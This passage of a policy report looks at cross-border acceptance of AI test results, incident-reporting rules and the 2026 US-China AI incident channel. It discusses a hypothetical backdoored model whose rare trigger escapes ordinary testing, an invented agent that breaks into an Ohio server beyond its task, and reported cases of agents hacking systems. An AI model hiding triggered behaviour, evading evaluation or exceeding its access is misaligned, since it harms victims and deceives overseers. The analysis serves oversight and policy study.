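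## When one side accepts the other side's test results

A test score has no practical effect until a regulator or buyer agrees to act on it. Even if the Shanghai laboratory measured Heron's chemistry skills well, and anchor models put Heron's score on the Maryland laboratory's scale, an American agency might still ignore the report. Governments have faced this problem for decades with phones, firewalls and electrical goods. They have often refused foreign results even when both sides tested to the same written standard.

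### From a test to a decision

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to sell a wireless router in the United States. A standard sets limits on things such as radio interference, and a laboratory tests a sample router against them. The laboratory must be accredited, meaning an independent body has inspected its staff, equipment and methods and found it competent. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate. The American regulator decides whether that certificate is enough to let the router into the country.

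Mutual recognition is an agreement to accept test results or certificates issued by another party's laboratories. It may cover only some of the steps between testing and approval. For example, two accreditation bodies can agree that each other's laboratories are competent, but a regulator that hasn't joined the agreement can still reject a router those laboratories tested.

### One text and two systems of certificates

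The closest precedent for AI is the Common Criteria, a method for evaluating the security of products like smart cards, firewalls and phones. ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, publish it as ISO/IEC 15408. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, members accept certificates that other members' authorities issue. The arrangement's website, Common Criteria, lists 18 countries that issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India. Another 18, including Britain, Pakistan and Ethiopia, only accept them. Membership reached 36 when Cyprus joined in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. No other country appears to have joined by May 2026, and China is not a member.

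China's national standard, GB/T 18336, is identical to ISO/IEC 15408, according to *Update on the IT Security Standards in China* by atsec, a testing company with an office there. China has also adopted the accompanying instructions for evaluators. The current Chinese version took effect in November 2024, according to Code of China's *GB/T 18336.1-2024* (2024). It follows the 2022 international edition, but ISO and the IEC published a new edition of the first part in May 2026, so the Chinese standard needs regular updates to stay identical.

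A company's laboratories in China and Europe can be treated differently. Applus+ Laboratories' *Shanghai IT laboratory receives ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation* reports that A2LA, an American accreditation body, found the company's Shanghai laboratory competent to evaluate products by the Common Criteria method. Clients can have a product checked there in advance, but the official evaluation must take place in Spain. The Spanish authority belongs to the arrangement and has approved the company's laboratories in Madrid and Barcelona.

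Chinese products can still get certificates. Italy's certification body issued one for Huawei's Mate 40 Pro phone in January 2022, and Sweden's issued one for Oppo's Find X5 Pro that March, both after evaluations by atsec. In these cases, the phone's origin mattered less than who vouched for it. Likewise, an AI developer in Hangzhou might find that Western buyers trust a Singaporean report on Heron more than one from Shanghai.

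China could join the arrangement as a country that only accepts certificates, as Pakistan has, without anyone having to trust a Chinese laboratory. It hasn't done so, so the refusal to accept the other side's test results is mutual. Chinese rules require certain network equipment and security products to pass tests at institutions approved by Chinese agencies, according to Inside Privacy's *Chinese authorities release catalog of network and cybersecurity products*. Foreign companies worry about what these testers may ask to see. *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that product reviews may require them to hand over source code and other intellectual property.

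Evaluations have seven levels of assurance, but members of the arrangement accept one another's certificates only up to the second, according to Applus+ Laboratories. Some European countries accept one another's certificates at higher levels for certain products, under a separate agreement. If AI followed this pattern, governments would accept foreign results on routine matters such as privacy long before they accepted results on nerve agents.

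### Accredited laboratories that a regulator won't use

China and the United States have cooperated more easily on accreditation. ISO/IEC 17025 sets out the competence requirements for testing laboratories of any kind. China's national accreditation body, CNAS, and American bodies such as A2LA all use it. CNAS and A2LA have also signed the mutual recognition arrangement of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, whose signatories assess one another and treat each other's accredited laboratories as equally competent.

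Regulators are not parties to that arrangement, so it may be worth little, as the American telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has shown. Until 2015, the FCC accepted tests only from laboratories in the United States or in countries with a mutual recognition agreement. It then opened the system to other countries. By 2025, Chinese laboratories tested 82 percent of electronic devices for the American market, while laboratories in the United States tested about 4 percent, according to the FCC chair, Brendan Carr.

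The FCC has since closed the system again in stages. In May 2025 it barred laboratories that a "foreign adversary" owns or controls, and it has denied or withdrawn recognition for 23 laboratories under that rule. In February 2026 it withdrew recognition from a telecoms laboratory belonging to CAICT, the government-affiliated institute that also publishes AI benchmarks, according to Eleos Compliance's *USA FCC Revokes Recognition for Selected Testing Laboratories* (2026). On 29 October 2026 the commissioners voted to reject all laboratories in China and other countries that deny American ones equal treatment. *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) reports that the ban should take effect in December 2028.

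The complaint about unequal treatment has some basis. China requires a safety and quality mark, the CCC, on 103 types of product, which make up about a fifth of American exports to China. Certification can include testing in a Chinese laboratory, and China has designated only six foreign organisations to do some of this testing, according to the US International Trade Administration's *China Standards for Trade*. The guide also says that companies often have to repeat tests because Chinese agencies set separate requirements.

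The FCC also had security reasons for the ban. One Chinese laboratory, SLG-CPC, admitted submitting falsified reports, which it blamed on poor internal review. Carr argued that laboratories see confidential product details, often months before the products go on sale, and could steal designs or let insecure equipment through. Chinese experts quoted in *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026) expected the ban to raise costs and disrupt supply chains.

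A false report from one laboratory is a good reason to inspect others, but it is weak evidence that they are dishonest. The October rule excludes careful Chinese laboratories along with careless ones because it is based on country, not quality of work. Carr's point about early access would apply even more strongly to AI, because a laboratory that tests an unreleased model learns what a rival's best system can do before other outsiders know it exists.

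### Where a foreign AI result could count

The international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, includes both countries. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, its members first met in Beijing in 2018, and its first chair worked for Huawei. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible for risks and how staff review them. China has adopted it as a national standard. The company in Hangzhou could therefore earn a certificate that buyers in many countries would recognise.

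That certificate wouldn't show whether Heron can help someone make a nerve agent. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same limit in ISO 27001, a similar standard for information security. That standard covers how a company manages its processes, but AI rules also have to address how a model behaves, which can change when a prompt is unfamiliar.

European standards have more legal force. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has listed under the AI Act, regulators presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. European committees have adopted some of SC 42's work, including its vocabulary, but are writing their own quality management standard instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001. That standard mainly helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental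 rights. A company with an ISO certificate may therefore need to do more before it can sell in Europe.

Under the AI Act, the EU can authorise certification bodies from a country with which it has an agreement, though neither China nor the United States appears to have one for AI. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and document the results. The company in Hangzhou could include the Shanghai laboratory's report in its file on Heron, and European officials could repeat the tests if they had doubts.

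Developers of public generative AI services in China must register them with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and submit a security assessment. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* calls this the main clearance system for such services. No published rule appears to let a foreign laboratory's report replace the assessment, which covers political content as well as ordinary harms. China could designate foreign testers for some subjects, as it has for the CCC mark, but it would be very unlikely to let an American laboratory judge political content, such as answers about Taiwan.

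The United States has no general approval process for AI models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. National security agencies, working with CAISI, are to write a classified benchmark that measures hacking ability and determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The Asia Society attributes the secrecy to concern that published thresholds could reveal sensitive information about attack and defence.

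A foreign laboratory cannot run a benchmark it isn't allowed to see, so its result could not replace the American one. The foreign result could still prompt American agencies to look more closely at a model. Close allies may come closer to accepting each other's results, since CAISI and UK AISI already test models together, as they did with Kimi K3 in July.

| Process | Who decides | Could a foreign laboratory's result count? |
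|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Buyers, mostly | Yes, but it covers management and not dangerous abilities |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | The developer, or a certification body the EU has authorised | A foreign body can certify only if its country has an agreement with the EU |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission | As evidence in the developer's file |
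| Chinese registration | The internet regulator | Apparently not as a replacement |
| US access before release | National security agencies and CAISI | Only as a reason to look more closely |

Any government that accepted a foreign certificate would have to know which model it covered. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on another company's model, which that company may change without notice. A certificate could then describe a system that no longer exists. Common Criteria certificates stay on the arrangement's main list for five years, which would be far too long for an AI model.

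Open weights make this easier. A certificate for Heron could include a digital fingerprint of the exact file, and a buyer could check that their copy matches. The buyer would still need new tests after retraining the model or connecting it to new tools.

Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 because demand was low and its National Cyber Security Centre thought that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security. It still accepts other members' certificates. Certificates might also prove less useful for AI if they take so long to arrange that officials learn more from a prompt, uncertified report.

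### Reasons to withhold a test

Evaluators often have good reason to withhold details that would make their results convincing to each other, since explaining how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to explaining how to build it. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes weighing how much a technique improves a model's safety against how much it improves its capabilities. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, each country would probably want even its adversary to use it. Where details are too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach instead.

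The proposal is sensible, but nobody can measure those percentages in advance, and the two governments would probably estimate them differently. Sharing results can also reveal as much as sharing methods. For example, if American evaluators told the Shanghai laboratory which attack a model had failed to complete, the laboratory would also learn which skills the model already had.

Governments are unlikely to release some of their most sensitive tests. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. Their work with Anthropic also produced a tool for detecting dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers are learning the method through an industry group, according to the Asia Society. Evaluators can therefore sometimes share a safeguard while keeping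 the test behind it secret.

Export controls and blacklists create legal obstacles. The exemption that followed the Huawei dispute may not cover private test questions, and the Entity List includes the model developer Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also used export rules to temporarily bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Taken literally, such a rule would exclude British evaluators as well as Chinese ones.

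An evaluator's official duties can also make its results harder for the other side to accept. The Commerce Department has told CAISI to compare the abilities of American AI systems with those of "adversary AI systems". That assignment gives a Chinese regulator an obvious reason to discount CAISI's reports, much as an American regulator would discount a Chinese laboratory's findings on censorship.

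CAISI's position inside the government has also been unstable. The Asia Society says the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026 over a past job at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its evaluation reports. The pause was evidently partial or brief, because the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared in July. Even so, a foreign government might wonder whether CAISI could publish a result that embarrassed the White House.

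Finally, the people who understand a test often cannot accept its result on their government's behalf. CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot approve or block a release. In China, several institutes can evaluate models but do not regulate them. The internet regulator has legal power but doesn't specialize in the most dangerous abilities. Even if researchers in Shanghai and Maryland agreed about Heron, they would still have to persuade their own governments.

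### The House committees' warning about Chinese models

In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party gave officials another reason to reject Chinese test results. After spending seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models, they concluded that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committees had requested documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and had received classified briefings.

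The committees also worry that the models are getting much better at hacking. They cite an American developer's finding from September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. These findings suggest that American evaluators can detect a Chinese model's abilities quite well, but a habit that appears only in rare circumstances would be much harder to find.

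Suppose Heron writes secure software unless the request names one particular company, and that this happens in one of every 10,000 ordinary requests. A laboratory that tests 1,000 ordinary requests has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the problem:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

A tester would need to send about 30,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing the triggered behavior once. A tester who guessed the trigger could find the behavior with a single request, but there are far too many possible triggers to try them all.

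The committees' warning is therefore plausible, and milder differences of this kind exist. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, repeats official claims more often in Chinese than in English. That doesn't show that any Chinese developer has deliberately hidden a trigger. The committees also have a reason to stress the danger, since they compare Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment and want an American alternative.

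The same limit applies to American models. A Chinese official could argue that ordinary tests might miss a hidden behaviour in a closed American model, and would have a stronger case because Chinese laboratories can't examine the weights. Both governments may decide that a pass from the other side's laboratory is worth little, though on this particular risk a pass from their own laboratory would be weak evidence too.

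### Would a common format help?

Wasi and colleagues think that laws alone will not let governments use one another's information about AI. They propose a machine-readable file that would travel with each model and record measures of bias, energy use under stated conditions, and the sources of its training data. Each country would keep its own legal limits but could use the same file to check whether a model meets them, so small companies would not have to prepare separate documents for every market.

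They also suggest, realistically, that such a file could spread through purchasing. The US government made lists of software components a common requirement by asking for them when it bought software, without negotiating a treaty. A hospital or ministry could ask for an AI file in the same way. But the format covers bias, energy and data sources, which have little bearing on cyberattacks or chemical weapons, so it would need many more fields to be useful for the most serious risks.

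The main objection is that the two sides lack trust more than they lack a format. The Common Criteria support this, since China has the same text and accredited laboratories but no recognition. A standard file could also make a false claim look more official. Faveri and colleagues find that ways of verifying claims helped build trust in other industries, and they want certification to connect the many different AI rules.

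Sheehan thinks the United States and China can benefit from exchanges without trusting each other. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a risk, the Americans shouldn't simply believe them, but a detailed conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. This gives each government a better idea of what the other may do, though it wouldn't be enough for a regulator to accept the other side's certificate.

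A common format would be more valuable if it made results easy to check. Suppose the Shanghai laboratory tests Heron on 300 hacking tasks. It first publishes a digital fingerprint of all its tasks, transcripts and grades, so that others could detect any later change. The Maryland laboratory then picks 40 tasks at random, reads their transcripts and reruns the tasks on its own copy of Heron. If the Shanghai laboratory had misreported 30 of the 300 results in ways that a careful reader could spot, the sample would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it had misreported only three, the chance would fall to about 35 percent, but three wrong results could change the score by at most one percentage point.

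The Shanghai laboratory would have to retire the 40 tasks it had shown, and neither side would want to show the other its questions about nerve agents. Both laboratories would also need the model, so the check wouldn't work for a closed model such as Osprey without the developer's help.

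## How AI incidents are reported within and between blocs

A government that rejects every foreign test certificate may still want to know when a foreign model breaks into a computer system. But most lawmakers wrote their reporting rules for domestic incidents, and reports filed in one bloc are usually not shared with others.

### Six parts of a reporting system

A reporting system needs a trigger (the kind of event that someone must report), a deadline, a recipient, and a list of required fields, such as the date and the harm done. It also needs rules on confidentiality and on whom the recipient may or must tell. Two countries can exchange reports even if their deadlines are days apart. Different triggers are a bigger obstacle to this exchange, because a country whose rules don't cover an event has no report to pass on.

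The EU's AI Act sets two duties to report incidents. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must report serious incidents to a national authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, so few companies may have to file such reports yet. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Developers that haven't signed must still report, but without the code's deadlines.

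In the United States, the states were the first to legislate on AI incident reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois also has a law, so an American developer may eventually have to report the same incident to several states.

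China's internet regulator requires much faster reporting, but its rules cover cybersecurity in general. Since November 2025, organisations that run networks in China have had to report incidents above certain damage thresholds, such as direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or a leak of one million people's data. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require companies to report illegal content they discover. No published Chinese rule appears to require developers to report when a model escapes control or breaks into a system abroad.

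The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that doesn't include China, has proposed a common form for reporting incidents. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) lists 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, covering the harm, the model, its task and the industry where it was used. Governments can adopt the form without changing their own rules on which incidents must be reported and by when.

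| Rules | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Required fields | Confidentiality and onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Authority in the country where the incident happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Commission's template | Officials protect trade secrets; the authority notifies the Commission |
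| EU, most capable models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response | Officials protect trade secrets; national authorities informed where appropriate |
| California | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether the model was in internal use | Exempt from public-records requests; the office may tell the federal government |
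| New York, from 2027 | Close to California's | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Close to California's | Close to California's |
| China, cybersecurity | Damage above a set level | Provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Systems affected, damage, likely cause, attack path, response | Provincial offices pass the worst cases to the national regulator |
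| OECD framework | Harm from an AI system, or a plausible risk of it | None | None | 29 criteria | Designed for sharing |

The Chinese deadlines are shorter mainly because the victim reports, and a victim knows at once that its systems are down. The European and Californian rules put the duty on the developer, who may need days to find out whether its model was responsible. Who reports also affects what the report contains. A Chinese report describes the attack path but has no required field for the AI model behind it. California's short list of required details also omits the model's exact version, which an evaluator in another country would need to reproduce the failure.

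### A break-in in Ohio

Suppose the company in Hangzhou used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train Heron, the invented open-weight model. The shipping firm in Rotterdam downloads Heron and builds an agent that tracks down missing customs papers. When the agent can't open a customer's records, it finds a flaw in a server belonging to a warehouse company in Ohio, breaks in and copies the files, which include the Social Security numbers of 4,000 Ohio residents. Repairs cost $1 million. The shipping firm discovers the break-in from its own logs two days later.

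The shipping firm may not have to tell anyone. Customs paperwork is probably not a high-risk use under the AI Act, in which case the Act doesn't require the firm to inform an authority or Heron's developer. Even if the use were high-risk, the report would go to the authority where the incident happened, and Ohio has no authority under the Act. The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, covers larger shipping firms and requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. But it was written for firms that suffer attacks, and it is unclear whether a firm must report when its own agent was the intruder.

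The Hangzhou company has a stronger duty on paper. Training Heron took more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt the company. If the break-in counts as a serious incident, the company must report it to the AI Office without undue delay, or within five days if it has signed the code. But the company may not learn of the break-in, because downloaded copies of Heron send no data back to it.

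In Ohio, the warehouse company has 45 days to notify the residents whose data the agent copied. If the company is listed in the United States and decides that the break-in is material to investors, it must also disclose the break-in within four business days. Neither notice has to name an AI model, and the company probably doesn't know which one attacked it. California's law doesn't apply, because Heron was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and the $1 million in damage is far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss.

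The Chinese rules don't apply either, since the break-in damaged no network in China. If the agent had hit a server in Shenzhen and caused the same loss, the server's operator would have had four hours to report it. But nobody in this case has a duty to inform the Chinese government. Officials in Beijing would probably learn of the break-in from the news, or because someone in Rotterdam chose to email someone in Hangzhou.

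Developers can report failures much more easily in models they run themselves than in models run by others. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Releasing a model's weights makes shared testing easier, but the developer, and therefore its government, learns less about what the model does in use.

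A partial remedy would be a rule that any authority receiving a report about a model must tell its developer. The AI Office could already do this through the EU representative that a foreign developer of such a model must appoint. A Chinese rule in force since 2021 could hinder reporting in the other direction, because it forbids people to give details of undisclosed software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese victim of an American AI agent could warn the maker of the flawed software, but might not be allowed to show a foreign safety institute how the agent got in.

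### What public databases miss

Most official reports are confidential, so researchers who count incidents rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects news reports that people submit. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the news automatically. Both started mainly with English-language reports. The AI Incident Database accepts articles in other languages, but it includes a Chinese article only if someone submits it.

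Large accidents in China reach the English-language press. In March 2025, a Xiaomi car crashed seconds after its driver-assistance system had been steering, killing three students, and newspapers around the world covered it. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Chengdu is much less likely to get that attention. Chinese media are censored, so even a search in Chinese would miss some events that embarrass officials.

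Gaps in incident databases make comparisons between countries almost meaningless. Suppose 100 incidents happen in each country in a year, and a database records 60 of the American ones and 10 of the Chinese ones. American AI looks six times as accident-prone as Chinese AI. If the database adds Chinese newspapers the next year and records 40 of another 100 Chinese incidents, Chinese incidents seem to have quadrupled. Officials in each country could cite one of these misleading results against the other.

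Two databases can give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose an English-language database lists 60 incidents in China and a Chinese-language one lists 50, with 20 on both lists. The Chinese-language database has found 20 of the 60 that the other one found, or a third. If that is its usual rate, its 50 incidents are a third of the total:

60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The databases together have recorded 90 different incidents, so they have missed about 60. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the two databases find incidents independently, but a fatal crash tends to appear in both and a censored event in neither. If the researchers don't recognise that a Chinese and an English article describe the same event, they count it twice and underestimate the overlap, which raises the estimate. A shared form with a date, a place and an exact model version would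 help them match reports even if the governments never exchanged a confidential report.

### The channel agreed in September

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. Later that year, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

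Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but didn't formalise it. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). According to 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent said the two sides should agree on risks including runaway agents and non-state actors. He also held OpenAI's management, "not a group of agents", responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

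The two governments announced the channel in nearly identical texts after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. The White House published the American text as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the American wording alongside that of China's State Council.

| | American text | Chinese text |
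|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government didn't use it in its text. Although the difference is probably only in vocabulary, it could matter in a dispute, because an official who wanted to keep quiet about a modest agent such as the one in Rotterdam could argue that it wasn't a super intelligence.

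Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The Associated Press called the Chinese statement "light on details" in a report that ABC News carried as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted to limit the arrangement and wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

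EconoTimes found that by mid-November the governments still hadn't published who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one. The choice of staff matters because none of the recipients in the table of reporting rules has a published link to the channel. The US Treasury secretary negotiated the channel, but the Treasury neither tests models nor collects AI incident reports. China's internet regulator receives the country's cybersecurity reports but was only a supporting agency in the 2024 talks.

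### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and he again described a direct channel for serious incidents. China's public summary of the September agreement hadn't mentioned testing.

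Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent reported that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then, in the same interview, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The narrower version would exclude smaller strikes, but it still goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

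The Reuters report does not mention the incident channel. As of early December, there appears to be no public announcement that a separate session of the dialogue took place, or that officials agreed on thresholds, contacts or test methods. Five days after the summit, a photo caption in the commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November, though an editor may have copied the September date. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

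### Can a channel work without definitions?

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel requires the two sides to accept that they share vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. He would still want named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. He sees miscalculation early in a crisis as the main danger. His colleagues at Tsinghua CISS, the university's international security centre, warn that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

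Others expect little from a notification channel unless both sides agree on when to use it. The security writer Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, so one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, reached a similar view in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* after speaking to people involved on the Chinese side. It said the November talks should settle which incidents to report, how soon, what to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. It also argued that the two governments can't coordinate at all unless they agree on what a major risk is.

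That last claim is too strong, because a channel also lets a government ask questions. If American investigators traced the Ohio break-in to Heron, they could ask Beijing whether it knew about the agent, even without a shared definition. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to warn the other about its own models. In this case a question would be more useful than an alert, because the Chinese government is unlikely to know what a copy of Heron did in Rotterdam.

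An official who volunteers an alert admits a failure, reveals something about what the country's models can do and may invite sanctions on the developer. Without a written threshold for reporting, that official has to justify the decision personally, so staying silent is safer. A threshold would make sending the alert a routine duty. The sceptics are probably right that few warnings will come through the channel while it lacks one.

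But clear rules also change what silence means. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 percent chance that the Chinese government ordered a break-in. If it was an accident, Beijing sends an alert with probability r, and if it was deliberate, Beijing sends nothing. When no alert arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate becomes:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − r))

If Beijing reports only 10 percent of accidents, its silence raises the estimate only slightly, to 22 percent. If it reports 90 percent, its silence raises the estimate to 71 percent, which would badly mislead the officials if Beijing was silent only because nobody had told it. For open-weight models, a strict duty to send alerts could therefore make a misreading more likely unless each side also agreed to ask before drawing a conclusion.

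Defining an incident wouldn't guarantee that the other side answers, either. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts, even though everyone knew the incident was serious. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the AI channel would be easy to set up but doubts the two sides will use it effectively.

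Several proposals try to make an answer more likely through regular contact. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. The model has limits, since China suspended the maritime talks in 2022 after a dispute over Taiwan and resumed them only in 2024. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want the two governments to talk regularly before they need to.

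logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel that carries only technical information and stays in use between emergencies. It would cover accidents, theft and misuse by non-state actors, while officials would handle attacks attributed to a state elsewhere. The trouble is that in the first hours nobody may know which of these has happened. The Ohio company would see the same intrusion whether a shipping firm's agent or an intelligence service was behind it. Officials would have to be able to use the technical channel before they had settled who was responsible.

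The two governments may not need to agree on a full definition of an incident to start. Tsinghua CISS suggests borrowing the categories of the International AI Safety Report, which separates misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The governments could also list a few examples that both would report, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control or an agent disabling a hospital network abroad. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details. Sharing an old incident that is already public would be an easy first exercise and would show each side what the other considers worth reporting.

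### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the French-led Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

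The Paris Call involves the private sector, which Harjani sees as lacking in the US–China channel. Companies are usually the first to learn when models they host fail, so an alert from OpenAI or Anthropic could arrive much faster than one that has to pass through a finance ministry. But the two governments best able to act on such an alert have not promised under the Call to receive it or pass it on. In the case of the Ohio break-in, the Call would help only if someone in Rotterdam, or a signatory who heard about the break-in, chose to report it.

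## How rival blocs kept exchanging safety data during the Cold War

American and Soviet officials had little reason to trust each other during the Cold War, yet their countries exchanged a good deal of data that protected lives. Both kept copies of the same scientific measurements and traded weather readings daily through an international organisation. They built separate satellites to detect the same distress signals and, after the Chernobyl disaster, promised to warn each other about nuclear accidents.

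### Two archives of the same measurements

The International Geophysical Year was a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Scientists from 67 countries measured the Earth's weather, oceans, magnetism and upper atmosphere on a common schedule. The Soviet Union agreed to take part only after Stalin's death in 1953, according to *Sixtieth anniversary of the International Geophysical Year (1957–2017)* by Lyubovtseva, Gvishiani and colleagues (2020).

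The organisers worried about losing the results. Much of the data from an earlier programme, the Polar Year of 1932, had disappeared during the Second World War, as NOAA's *Rockets, Radar, and Computers* recounts. So in April 1957 they set up World Data Centers to hold duplicate collections. The United States ran one set of centres and the Soviet Union another, each covering most of the research fields. Western Europe, Asia and Australia had further centres for some fields.

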